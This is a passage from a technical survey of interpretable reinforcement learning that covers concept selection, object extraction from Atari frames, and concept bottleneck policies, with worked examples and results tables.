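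### A four-state example

Raman and colleagues illustrate the choice of concepts with a loop of four states, numbered 1 to 4. The agent can move left, move right or stay. It receives a reward of 1 in odd states and nothing in even ones. The best policy is to stay in an odd state and leave an even one.

Suppose the policy may use only one concept. If the concept is "the number is even", the policy can follow the best plan exactly. If it is "the number is divisible by 3", the policy can distinguish only state 3 from the others, so it has to take the same action in states 1, 2 and 4. Its best choice is to keep moving in one direction until it reaches state 3 and then stay there. It therefore leaves state 1, where it should have stayed.

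The paper gives the average values as 9.5 and 9.1, which correspond to a discount factor of 0.9. The other figures below follow by arithmetic from the paper's definitions but do not appear in it. In the last column, the agent moves right.

| State | Reward | Best possible value | Value with "even" | Value with "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9.00 |
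| 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 8.19 |
| Average | | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.07 |

For "even", ε is 0 because states 1 and 3 have identical action values, as do states 2 and 4. The bound is also 0, so the policy loses nothing.

"Divisible by 3" merges states 1 and 2. Staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10, or 10, in state 1 and 0 + 0.9 × 9, or 8.1, in state 2, a difference of 1.9. Moving is worth 9.1 in state 1 and 9 in state 2, a difference of 0.1. ε is the larger difference, 1.9, so the bound is 2 × 1.9 / 0.1², or 380.

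No value in this problem exceeds 10, so even a policy that never received any reward could not lose more than 10. The largest actual loss is 0.9, in state 1. A guarantee that the loss will not exceed 380 is therefore true but uninformative.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2. This threshold is 0.05 in this example and 0.005 if γ is 0.99. Under the bound, the loss goes to zero as ε does, which can justify using ε as a target. But the bound is not evidence that a feature set with a large ε is bad, or of which of two imperfect sets is better. Raman and colleagues say that a tighter bound would be hard to get because the squared term is standard for approximate abstractions.

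How fast performance declines in practice depends on the task. Experiments in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) merged states more and more coarsely. In tasks with a goal, behaviour stayed close to optimal until the merging removed information needed to reach the goal, and then the agent earned no reward. In randomly generated tasks, many policies were nearly as good as the best one, so losing information did less harm.

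Q-distance can also be stricter than necessary. In Pong, "up" may be the best action in two states whose values differ widely because the agent is about to score in one of them. The Q-distance between these states is large, even though a readable rule could treat them alike without choosing a worse action.

### The integer program

DRS turns the selection into an integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, in this case 0 or 1:

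```
unknowns    x[j]   = 1 if the set includes concept j
            Y[s,t] = 1 if states s and t count as separated

minimise    the sum of D(s,t) * (1 - Y[s,t]) over all pairs

subject to
  (a)  the sum of x[j] is at most k
  (b)  Y[s,t] can be 1 only if some selected concept
       has different answers in s and t
  (c)  Y[s,t] can be 1 only if Y = 1 for every pair
       with a larger Q-distance
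  (d)  Y = 1 for at least a share rho of the pairs
       whose best actions differ
```

In the four-state example with k = 1, the pairs of states that "even" merges have a total Q-distance of 0, and those that "divisible by 3" merges have a total of 3.8, so the program selects "even". Four pairs of states have different best actions. "Even" separates all four, while "divisible by 3" separates only two and so would also violate condition (d) if rho were 0.75.

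Raman and colleagues prove that the solution has the smallest possible ε for k concepts if rho is 0 and condition (c) applies. In their experiments, however, they set rho to 0.75 and dropped condition (c), because enforcing that strict order worsened results in CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The proof therefore doesn't cover the tested version, which minimises the sum of the Q-distances between merged states and may accept one bad merger in exchange for many small improvements.

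A second theorem deals with inaccurate action values. If every estimated Q-value is within δ of the true one, the resulting ε is at most 4δ above the minimum. This theorem also relies on the original form of the program.

The program compares pairs of states, and a game like Pong has far too many states for that. The researchers therefore record an agent's play and count states as one if they have the same answers to every question in the bank. In 200,000 steps of Pong, they found only 1,951 different combinations of answers. Their selection algorithms took less than ten minutes in every task.

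A neural network that predicts the answers from images will get some of them wrong, so the researchers developed a variant called DRS-log. It replaces condition (b) with a limit based on the probability that at least one selected concept still separates two states. Suppose that a concept's true answers for two states differ and that the network is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. Its two predictions differ if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. With two such concepts, the probability that at least one separates the states rises to 0.935. The new limit therefore favors overlapping concepts that would be redundant if every answer were exact.

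Raman and colleagues also prove that no selection of features is safe against the worst possible errors. Even if each predictor is wrong in only one state, those errors may all fall in the same state and make the two most different states look identical.

### Results

The researchers tested DRS in five tasks: CartPole, the key-and-door puzzle MiniGrid, Pong, Boxing, and a simulator of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. They compared it with three simpler methods. One chose concepts at random, one chose the concepts whose answers varied most, and a greedy method added concepts one at a time, choosing whichever best explained differences in Q-values. Each method could keep a quarter of the bank, or 3 of 12 concepts in CartPole and 11 of 44 in MiniGrid.

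The table compares DRS with the best alternative. In the middle column, the agents received exact answers. For the last column, the researchers deliberately undertrained most of the predictors and policies and then simulated a person who corrects half of the concepts.

| Task | Reward with exact answers | Reward after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% higher | 40% higher |
| MiniGrid | 28% higher | 87% higher |
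| Glucose | 44% higher | not tested |
| Boxing | 5% higher | 0.5% higher |
| Pong | lower | 4% higher |

The differences were large in the small tasks and close to zero in Boxing. When the answers were predicted rather than exact, DRS and DRS-log performed best or nearly best in all four tasks with images, including Pong. In CartPole they were at least 58% ahead.

In MiniGrid, DRS selected on average three of the four concepts that describe which way the agent is facing, while the variance and greedy methods selected none. The agent needs this information to choose between turning and walking.

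Selecting concepts well did not make up for inaccurate predictors. With three concepts in CartPole, agents scored 77 out of 100 when the predictors were 95% accurate and 43 when they were 85% accurate. The predictors that Raman and colleagues trained on CartPole images were at least 95% accurate for positions but only about 85% for velocities, which fits the earlier calculation about derived features.

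They also tested whether DRS can reproduce a choice people made by hand, but on photographs of birds, with no agent involved. Earlier research had used 112 hand-picked attributes out of 312. DRS selected the same 112, but so did the method that picks attributes that vary a lot. This is good evidence that automatic selection can replace manual work on that dataset, but not evidence for Q-distance.

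Selecting concepts does not make the whole policy readable either. In these experiments, a neural network turned the concepts into an action. In Pong, the network received 57 concepts and had two layers of 256 units. A person can see which concepts the agent uses but not how it combines them, unless someone distils the network into a tree or program.

DRS also does little to prevent shortcuts. The Pong bank includes the height of the opponent's paddle, which is almost always close to the ball's height. A question about the paddle therefore separates nearly the same pairs of states as a question about the ball, and Q-distance gives no reason to prefer the ball. A person would still have to notice the problem and delete the paddle concept from the bank.

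### What the selection starts from

DRS can only choose concepts that are already in its candidate bank. In their experiments, Raman and colleagues built the banks by applying thresholds to hand-made features, such as positions, velocities and the offset between paddle and ball. If a bank for Seaquest had no concept about oxygen, DRS would return the best k concepts it had, and the agent would still run out of air.

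A language model can write candidate features. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a model wrote short functions such as "key ahead" and "door locked ahead" for a grid puzzle, along with a policy that used them. Both functions check the cell directly ahead in the agent's own view of the grid, so they need no privileged information. But that view already gives each cell's contents as a code, so neither function has to recognise a key or a door in an image. When a policy failed, the researchers described the failure to the model in English and asked for a new version.

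Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, automated this feedback. Their system, LIMEN, uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write two programs, one that computes the agent's inputs from the raw simulator state and one that computes its rewards. LIMEN trains agents with these programs, then gives the model the results so it can revise them. In a task where the agent has to place one object next to another, agents with both programs succeeded 99% of the time. With raw inputs and only the rewards written by the model, they succeeded 19% of the time. A person still has to supply the simulator state and a measure of success. A typical run also has 30 candidate pairs of programs, and LIMEN trains new agents for almost every pair.

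DRS avoids this repeated training because it takes its Q-values from an existing policy. This means an agent, usually an uninterpretable neural one, must be trained for the task before selection can begin. The agent need not be very good. In MiniGrid, DRS worked well even with a policy trained for only 100,000 steps. But the state pairs DRS compares come from recordings of that agent's play. If the agent always dies before collecting six divers in Seaquest, the recordings contain no state with a full submarine, and DRS has no basis for selecting the feature "the submarine is full".

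## Extracting object coordinates from pixels

In most of the work described so far, a simulator supplied a correct list of objects. An agent that receives only pixels must compute this list itself, and errors in the objects' positions make its rules less reliable. Several research groups have built such agents since 2022, and some have measured how much worse they perform than agents given the true objects.

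### One frame through a full pipeline

The original SCoBots agents got their objects from OCAtari. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) replaced OCAtari with components that learn mostly without labels. In the opening frame of Pong from earlier, the ball is at x = 78 and y = 115, and the agent's paddle is at x = 140 and y = 96.

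The agent shrinks the frame to 128 by 128 pixels and passes it to SPACE, a neural network that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2020. SPACE divides the frame into a 16 by 16 grid. For each cell, it outputs the probability that an object is present, the position and size of a box around the object, and an embedding of the object's appearance. The ball should appear in the eighth column and ninth row.

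During training, SPACE rebuilds every frame from its own outputs. One part of the network draws the objects in their boxes, another draws the background, and training reduces the difference between the combined picture and the original. This requires no labels for the ball. However, the shrunken ball covers only about four of the 16,384 pixels, so a network that leaves it out can still rebuild nearly the whole frame.

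For this reason, the researchers add Motion and Object Continuity (MOC), a training scheme from 2023. They take the most common value of each pixel over 100 frames, which gives a picture of the empty court. Anything in a frame that differs from this picture has probably moved, and MOC penalises SPACE if its boxes don't match those areas. A second penalty makes the embeddings of one object in consecutive frames more similar and those of different objects less similar. A hand-written filter then discards boxes outside the area where moving objects can appear, which removes the score digits.

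The agent now has three unlabelled boxes. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings from a set of example frames into k groups, each with a centre, and the agent assigns every new object to the group with the nearest centre. The researchers set k to the number of relevant object types, which is three in Pong. To name a group, they looked up the 24 examples closest to its centre, which OCAtari had labelled, and took the most common label. They concede that this step is not strictly unsupervised.

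A tracker matches each object with the closest one in the previous frame so that the agent can compute speeds. Next, the relation functions from the original SCoBots turn the objects into a list of numbers. One number is the vertical distance between the centres of the ball and the paddle, which is 13 pixels in this frame.

PPO then trains a small neural network to choose actions from these numbers. The last component, ECLAIRE (Zarlenga and colleagues, 2021), distils that network into rules. The researchers record 50,000 situations from the network's play, with a random action in a quarter of cases to make the situations more varied. ECLAIRE fits if-then rules that reproduce the network's choices. A rule could look like this:

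```
IF ball.y - paddle.y > 5 AND ball.speed_x > 0 THEN DOWN
```

When several rules with different actions apply to the same situation, the agent follows the one with the highest confidence. A person therefore cannot tell what the agent will do from a single rule without checking the others. Grandien and colleagues also say that their rule sets are too large, and the individual conditions too long, to interpret easily.

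### The cost of giving up true coordinates

The researchers trained agents for Pong and Boxing with true objects from OCAtari and with objects extracted from the screen. They also varied the set of relations and the size of the neural network. In the table, "pruned" means that people kept only the relations they considered relevant, and the number of layers refers to the network that ECLAIRE distilled. The highest possible score is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

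| Configuration | Network, true objects | Network, extracted objects | Rules, true objects | Rules, extracted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, pruned, two layers | 19.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Pong, unpruned, two layers | 17.4 | 16.8 | 4.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong, pruned, one layer | 14.6 | −1.0 | 10.6 | −3.8 |
| Boxing, unpruned, two layers | 93.0 | 65.0 | 91.2 | 51.8 |
| Boxing, pruned, two layers | 78.8 | 39.8 | 67.2 | 37.8 |

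In the best Pong configuration, the agent lost little by working from pixels. Its rules scored 14.4, compared with 9.3 for a human player and 16.4 for an ordinary neural agent that plays from the screen. In Boxing, the best rules lost over 40% of their score when they used extracted objects and fell well short of the 90.3 a neural agent reached from pixels.

These figures are uncertain because the researchers trained only one agent per configuration and averaged its score over five episodes. The two rule sets in the first row have standard deviations of about three points, so their difference of 0.6 could easily be chance. The first row also shows the most favourable of the four Pong configurations. With one layer instead of two, the neural agent with extracted objects dropped to −1.0, which nobody could have predicted from the quality of the object extractor alone.

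### How errors accumulate

Each stage of the pipeline inherits the errors of the stage before it. Suppose the extractor finds an object 95% of the time and names it correctly in 95% of those cases, and that all errors are independent. The agent then identifies a given object correctly in about 90% of frames. To compute the distance between two objects, it needs both to be correct, which happens in about 81% of frames. To compute how fast they are approaching each other, it needs both to be correct in two consecutive frames, which happens only about 66% of the time.

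Undetected objects cause a further problem. If SPACE doesn't find the ball, the relation extractor sets every relation that involves the ball to zero. The vertical distance between ball and paddle is also zero when the two are exactly level, so a rule that uses only this distance would treat both cases the same way. In Pong, SPACE missed the ball more often than any other object.

The extractor did worst in Skiing, where it identified about four out of five objects correctly and labelled many trees as the player. The pipeline numbers the objects of each class by their distance from the player, so mistaking a tree for the player can change which tree is "tree 1" and every distance to the player. Grandien and colleagues did not train a Skiing agent because the game gives its reward so late that ordinary neural agents also struggle with it.

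Distillation can increase the performance lost to extraction errors, but does not always. In unpruned Boxing with two layers, replacing the network with rules lowered the score by 1.8 points when the objects were correct and by 13.2 when they were extracted, probably because rules, like decision trees, are sensitive to small errors near a threshold. In the best Pong configuration, however, distillation lowered the score slightly less with extracted objects than with correct ones.

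Engineers can check each separate stage by itself, as the researchers did when they found the mislabelled trees, and replace it without rebuilding the rest. However, SPACE's training treats a missed ball as a few wrong pixels, and because that training finishes before the agent begins to play, the agent's defeats don't correct this.

### Refining coordinates with reward

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent's rewards to improve its object coordinates. The system, INSIGHT, starts with vision foundation models, which are large networks already trained on a wide range of images. These models are too slow to run at every step of a game, so the researchers use them once to create training labels.

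The method first trains an ordinary neural agent for 10 million steps and records 10,000 consecutive frames near the end. The FastSAM model outlines the objects in every tenth frame, and DeAot tracks them through the frames in between. This gives a dataset that pairs each frame with the positions and sizes of its objects. A small network then learns to predict these values directly from the last four frames. It has room for 256 objects with two coordinates each per frame, or 2,048 coordinates across the four frames.

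INSIGHT's readable policy is a set of equations that compute a score for each action from the coordinates, using only sums, products, squares and cubes. A penalty during training keeps the equations short by pushing most of the coefficients to zero. Such a policy is hard to learn by trial and error because short equations can express few of the behaviours that an agent needs to try while learning.

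A second policy therefore does the exploring. This neural actor is an ordinary network that receives the internal embedding of the perception network instead of the coordinates. It plays the game and learns from reward, while the equations learn to reproduce its action probabilities. Unlike in VIPER, both policies learn at the same time. The perception network also keeps changing, and the training minimises a sum of four terms:

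```
loss = reinforcement-learning loss of the neural actor
     + difference between the equations and the neural actor
     + 0.001 * penalty for long equations
     + 2 * error of the predicted objects
```

The last term keeps the coordinates close to the labels from the foundation models. The first two terms let the perception network become more accurate where this helps the agent play or helps the equations imitate it. After training, the agent needs only the perception network and the equations.

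Luo and colleagues tested INSIGHT on nine Atari games with three training runs each. In the table, the pixel agent has the same network architecture but does not learn from object labels. The coordinate agent also has a neural policy, but its policy receives the predicted coordinates.

| Game | INSIGHT | Pixel agent | Coordinate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 1,614 |
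| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 934 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 13,269 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 718 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,411 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 357 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,257 |

INSIGHT had a higher average score than the pixel agent in seven games, although several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The coordinate agent did worse than the pixel agent in six. Luo and colleagues conclude that coordinates are not expressive enough for an agent to learn from directly. The coordinates must still contain the necessary information, since INSIGHT's equations also use them and scored more than twice as much as the coordinate agent in BeamRider. The neural actor seems to help mainly by finding a good policy to fit the equations to.

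The earlier *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng et al., 2022) also combined extracted objects with readable formulas. It took the objects from SPACE and searched for formulas with genetic programming, which repeatedly changes and recombines candidates and keeps the best. SPACE is slow, so its features stayed fixed while the policy was trained. In Luo and colleagues' tests, an agent that used SPACE needed 50 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for INSIGHT.

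Zheng and colleagues reported that their system scored 20.2 points in Pong, almost the same as INSIGHT, but only 792 in Space Invaders, where INSIGHT scored 1,233. Luo and colleagues could not run the older system on the other games because its published code was incomplete. The two systems also differ in too many ways for this comparison to show what caused the gap. Better evidence comes from a version of INSIGHT with a frozen perception network, which scored clearly lower than the full system in all five games in the main analysis.

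Reward also changed which objects the network located well. For objects that the equations used, the average position error was lower than in the frozen version in eight games and higher in Breakout. The error fell from 3.1% of the frame size to 1.3% in Pong and from 3.7% to 1.9% in Seaquest. Averaged over all objects, it rose in seven games. The improvement on the objects used may be partly a selection effect, because equations learned alongside the coordinates may come to rely on objects that are easy to locate.

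The remaining errors can be large enough to affect what the equations mean. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the average error for the relevant objects was still almost 15% of the frame size, but the agent scored 32.7. Either the game doesn't require precise positions, or the predicted values represent something other than what their names suggest. Someone reading a term such as "height of the third car" cannot tell which is true without comparing the predicted values with the screen.

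INSIGHT's equations are also hard to read even when the coordinates are accurate. In a policy for Pong, one of the scores for doing nothing begins like this, with the terms slightly rearranged:

```
1.1 - 0.56 * y_agent_1^2
    - 0.76 * y_agent_1 * y_opponent_3
    - 0.33 * y_opponent_1 * y_opponent_2 ...
```

The number at the end of each name is the frame, from 1 for the oldest to 4 for the current one. The full expression has more than 20 terms, none of which contains the ball. In a decision that Luo and colleagues examined, the agent relied more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball, so INSIGHT had apparently found the same shortcut as SCoBots.

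The researchers had the language model GPT-4 explain the equations in English to help readers. It correctly identified the influential variables but misdescribed how the agent's paddle was moving, and some of its claims about what triggers an action were unconvincing. GPT-4's explanations are post-hoc, although the policy itself is not.

### True states and human gaze as training aids

An agent can learn to extract the state from images more directly if a simulator supplies the right answers during training. Lanier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a predictor that turns a short sequence of images into state variables, such as the angle of a pole, and a policy that receives only these predictions. Both learn together:

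```
action = policy(predictor(images))
loss   = reinforcement-learning loss + beta * prediction error
```

The number beta sets how strongly training favours accurate predictions over reward. After training, the agent no longer needs the true state.

In tests on six control tasks, including two versions of CartPole, this method usually learned faster than agents that went straight from images to actions. Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, was an exception. There an ordinary agent did as well from images as one that received the true state, and the new method did worse. It improved when the policy received two extra numbers with no assigned meaning, though these made little difference in most of the other tasks. Adding unnamed numbers can therefore recover information that the named state lacks, but a reader cannot tell what they contribute.

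Lanier and colleagues also tried training the parts separately. In one test, they trained a policy on the true state, froze it, and then gave it predictions of that state instead. This nearly always worked poorly, because the policy had never learned to cope with prediction errors. The result suggests that Atari agents trained on objects read from the game's memory, as Delfosse and colleagues proposed, need the later fine-tuning with a detector.

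The researchers measured interpretability by the error of the predicted state. In CartPole, the mean squared error was 0.20 for their method and 56 for the embedding of an ordinary agent. But the embedding had not been trained to list the variables in the same order or on the same scale, so a large error was to be expected even if it contained all the information. The policy itself was also a neural network, so a person could see the agent's estimate of the pole's state but not why it moved the cart to the left.

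In *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026) use recordings of where a person looked while playing. Their agent learns weighted logic rules by imitating that person's moves, not from reward. They call the system GRAIL, the same name as the method in *GRAIL* (2026) that learns valuation functions.

One network in the gaze-guided system receives a frame and outputs the probability that each of a fixed list of statements is true, for example that an enemy is close to the player. OCAtari provides the correct answers during training. A second network predicts where a person would look. For every object, the system adds up the predicted gaze inside its box to get a score s between 0 and 1. For a statement about two objects, it combines their scores and multiplies the result by the statement's probability:

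```
new value = probability * (1 - (1 - s1) * (1 - s2))
```

Suppose "the enemy is close" and "the diver is close" both have a probability of 0.9, and the predicted gaze is 0.6 on the enemy, 0.1 on the player and 0.05 on the diver. The new values are 0.58 for the enemy and 0.13 for the diver. The rules about the enemy now count for much more than those about the diver, although both objects are equally likely to be close. This makes the policy harder to read, because a low value for the diver may mean either that it is far away or that people would not look at it.

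The effect on the scores depended on the game:

| Game | With gaze | Same system without gaze | Neural imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,308 | 2,519 | 306 |
| Seaquest | 502 | 454 | 139 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 24.6 | 29.7 |

These are averages over 50 evaluation runs. The gain in Asterix was large, but so was the standard deviation with gaze, at 3,766. The gain in Seaquest was small compared with the variation between runs. Both logic-based versions did much better than neural imitation in Asterix and Seaquest, partly because researchers had written rules for each game. The neural agents had to infer everything from one player's recordings.

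### Newer ways to find and name objects

More recent detectors need less preparation for each environment. *SegDAC* (2025) finds objects with two pre-trained models that stay fixed during training. A person enters a short list of words, such as "robot", "cube" and "background". One model draws boxes around matching areas, and the other outlines the object inside each box. The second model receives the box without the word, so a wrong name does not affect the outline. Replacing all the words with synonyms had no measurable effect on the agent's performance. The method is meant to help agents cope with changes in how a scene looks, known as visual generalisation. Its agents do not use readable rules, and a rule about a cube would still depend on the cube being named correctly.

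In *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), a vision-language model receives a list of outlined segments, with their boxes and main colours, and adds an object name to each. The model is also prompted to identify which positions could help to choose the next movement, and encouraged to leave out properties that do not affect it. For SCoBots, people did both tasks by naming the clusters and pruning the relations.

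*See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) goes further and has such a model play Atari games. The model lists the objects in a frame with their coordinates and its confidence in each, then chooses an action from the frame and the list. For comparison, it also plays with correct coordinates from the console's memory. A person can read the list and check the coordinates, but has no rule that connects them to the action the model chooses.

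### What people still supply

Extracting objects from pixels removes the need to read a simulator's memory during play, but much manual work remains. Grandien and colleagues took the number of object types and their names from OCAtari. FastSAM does not require the number of objects in advance, but it produces only numbered segments. The prompt that Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 already contained names such as "y_opponent_1", so someone had to match the numbers to the objects.

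The number of objects is also partly fixed in advance. In SCoBots, a person decides how many of each type the policy can use. If four enemies are on the screen and the policy has room for two, the agent discards the two farthest from the player. "Enemy 1" therefore means "the nearest enemy", and its position can jump across the screen when another enemy becomes the nearest. Logic rules avoid this problem in the policy because a single rule can apply to any enemy, but the network that Prabhakar and colleagues trained still evaluates a fixed list of statements.

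People wrote the relation functions in SCoBots and the statements and rules in the gaze-guided system. INSIGHT does without relation functions, which makes its equations longer. If someone had supplied the distance between the ball and the paddle, one term could have replaced several.

The designer must also choose which frames the extractor learns from. Grandien and colleagues collected frames with an agent that played at random, which is enough in Pong because all the objects are visible from the start. In a game where new enemies appear only after the first level, a random agent may never reach them, and SPACE would have no examples of them. INSIGHT uses frames from a trained agent, which sees more of the game but must first learn to play.

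All of these methods also assume that the world consists of objects with positions. The end-to-end SCoBots agent extracts only an object's location and type. In Skiing, the skier's orientation determines where he goes next, but the policy receives the same input for two skiers in the same place with different orientations.

MOC adds the assumption that important things move. The picture of the empty court includes everything that stays in place, so a ladder in Kangaroo would be part of the background. If the camera itself moves, as in a driving game, most of the picture changes and it becomes harder for the method to separate objects from scenery. Grandien and colleagues doubt that motion is as useful in scenes more complex than Atari games.

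Foundation models do not depend on motion, but they cannot distinguish which segments matter for a task. In Ms. Pac-Man, FastSAM and DeAot found 98% of the objects on OCAtari's list, but only 31% of the segments they returned were on it. Luo and colleagues describe the rest as irrelevant, but OCAtari's list leaves out the maze, so a piece of wall would count as an error even if it were useful.

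## Concepts learned from labels

An object extractor gives an agent the positions of objects, but someone still has to write a function for every relation the policy uses. Researchers can avoid writing these functions by labelling situations by whether a concept holds, then training a neural network to predict the labels.

### The concept bottleneck policy

A concept bottleneck policy has two parts. A predictor g turns an observation into concepts, and a second function f turns the concepts into an action:

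```
concepts = g(observation)
action   = f(concepts)
```

Because f receives nothing else, the image can affect the action only through the concepts. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) builds such a policy for DoorKey, the key-and-door puzzle from MiniGrid. The predictor receives an image and outputs 12 concepts, including the agent's position and direction, the positions of the key and the door, and whether the door is open. A network with two layers of 64 units then chooses the action, so this step is as hard to interpret as in the experiments with automatic concept selection.

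Both parts can learn together by minimising one loss:

```
loss = L_RL + lambda * L_C
```

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and L_C measures how far the predicted concepts are from the labels. For a yes-or-no concept, L_C is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that g gives to the correct answer. If the door is open, the loss is 0.22 when g gives "open" a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 when g gives it a probability of 0.1. Lambda sets how much accurate concepts count relative to reward, as beta did in the loss of Lanier and colleagues. If lambda is zero, the value called "door open" is an ordinary network output and need not indicate whether the door is open.

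*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes two alternatives from image classification. Engineers can train g and f independently, with f learning from the true concepts, or train g first and then train f on g's predictions.

### Correcting a concept at run time

A person can overwrite a wrong concept while the agent is running. Suppose g has classified a closed door in front of the agent as open, so the agent would try to walk through it. If the person changes this one value to "closed", f can select the action that opens the door instead. Ye and colleagues show cases in DoorKey where correcting only this concept corrects the action.

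They also tested corrections on a larger scale by adding errors to the predicted concepts in four environments. Where the concepts were discrete, each value had a 20% chance of changing at random. Rewards dropped considerably, then rose again as the researchers restored more of the true values, starting with the concepts that helped most.

The true values came from a simulator. A person could not supply them fast enough for an Atari game that shows 60 frames a second, but could if decisions were minutes apart, as in insulin dosing. Even then, there may be time to check only a few concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) therefore prioritises those whose values are most likely to change the prediction. Raman and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how errors combine, that the same amount of checking helps more when the policy uses concepts more relevant to its decisions.

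Changing a policy's concepts can also show what the policy relies on. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) altered the concepts that agents in a team had about each other. If the team then performed worse, its agents were coordinating. In a capture-the-flag game, one agent performed worse only when Grupen altered its concepts about the attacking opponent and its own flag. This showed that the agent was the defender.

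### Where the labels come from

Joint training needs a label for every state the agent visits. CPM, a joint training method from 2023, used between 1 million and 15 million labelled states per task in tests by Ye and colleagues. A simulator can supply these labels automatically as privileged state information, but joint training is impossible without a simulator.

LICORICE reduces the number of labels by spreading them over several rounds of training. Each round works as follows:

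1. The agent plays with its current policy and saves a random sample of the states it visits, usually one in ten. This avoids long runs of nearly identical pictures.
2. Five separate concept predictors, trained on the labels collected so far, make predictions for the saved states.
3. An annotator labels the states on which the five disagree most. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the round's labels run out.
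4. The main predictor g trains on all the labels.
5. LICORICE freezes g and trains f by trial and error with PPO.

For a concept with a few possible values, disagreement is 1 minus the share of predictors that give the most common answer. If three of the five predictors classify the door as open, disagreement is 0.4. With 300 labels and two rounds in DoorKey, the annotator labels 150 of 1,500 saved states per round, usually 20 at a time. The rounds matter because an agent early in training rarely gets past the door, so labels from its play alone would include few images from the other side.

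The table below shows reward as a percentage of the reward an agent gets with the true concepts. Concept error is the share of wrong concept values, except in CartPole, where it is the mean squared error. In DynamicObstacles, the agent must cross a small grid while avoiding two moving balls.

| Environment | Labelled states | Reward | Concept error | Reward with GPT-4o's labels | Error in GPT-4o's labels |
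|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 100% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.24 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 99% | 5% | 83% | 30% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 99% | 0% | 88% | 13% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 100% | 5% | 22% | about 80% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 100% | 24% | 13% | 87% |

LICORICE needed roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels than CPM for about the same reward. In CartPole, the best of three simpler ways to use the same number of labels reached a reward of only 36%. In Pong, however, an agent that used all its labels on the first 5,000 states reached 98%. LICORICE's main advantage there was in reducing concept error from 54% to 24%.

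A high reward does not show that the concepts are correct, so anyone who wants to rely on the concept values has to check them separately. With 1,000 labels in Pong, LICORICE reached 99% of the possible reward although 65% of its concept values were wrong. Many of the wrong values may have been close, because a ball position that is off by one pixel counts as an error.

The budgets also understate the labelling work, because each labelled state needs a value for every concept. In DoorKey, 300 states require 3,600 values, and in Pong, 5,000 states require 35,000. The labels in the main condition came from source code and game memory, not from people, although Ye and colleagues describe it as perfect human annotation. People could easily mark the position of a key on a grid, but in Pong they would have to supply the paddle's acceleration and its "jerk" (the rate at which acceleration changes),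 and jerk alone has 704 possible values.

### A vision-language model as labeller

Ye and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the pictures. Their prompts explained the coordinate system and what each object looks like, for example that a red triangle is the agent and that an open door disappears from view. This worked fairly well in the two grid environments and badly in the other three.

GPT-4o's errors varied widely between concepts. In CartPole, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle with a mean squared error of 0.01, but its errors for the two velocities were 0.31 and 0.63, even though it received four consecutive frames, enough to infer motion. In DoorKey, it was wrong about whether the door was open 38% of the time, not much better than chance. In Pong, its ball positions were wrong at least 98% of the time.

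More of these labels did not always help. In Boxing, the reward fell from 34% to 22% when the budget rose from 1,000 to 3,000 states. The trained predictor was also worse than its teacher in this game, with an error of 98%.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may label game frames better. In image classification, however, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) still finds that labels from vision-language models make concepts less accurate. The paper proposes combining such a model with a small number of expert labels. For each concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process estimates the value for a new image from labelled images with similar embeddings, along with how uncertain the estimate is. Expert labels for as little as 1% of the data gave more accurate concepts than the vision-language model alone. An agent would probably need new expert labels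 as it improved, because it would reach situations unlike those the experts had seen.

### Segmentation masks as noisy labels

In *CDE*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) use labels they expect to be wrong. Concept-Driven Exploration (CDE) trains robot arms from wrist-camera images. GPT-4 reads a task such as "Open the microwave door" and names the object to interact with, here the door handle. A vision-language model then produces a segmentation mask, which marks the object's pixels.

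The agent encodes the picture into one embedding for when the object is visible and another for when it is not. A small network learns to reconstruct this mask from the first embedding, but the agent does not receive the mask as an input. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which pushes information about the object into the embedding. The agent also receives the error as an extra reward, so it looks for views of the object that it cannot yet reconstruct well. After training, the agent works without the vision-language model.

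CDE succeeded in 88% of attempts on average across five simulated tasks. When Mao and colleagues corrupted the masks to 25% accuracy, it still succeeded at least 70% of the time in every task, while the success rate of agents that received the masks directly fell as low as 30% in one task and 0% in another. On a real robot arm, CDE lifted an object in eight of ten attempts.

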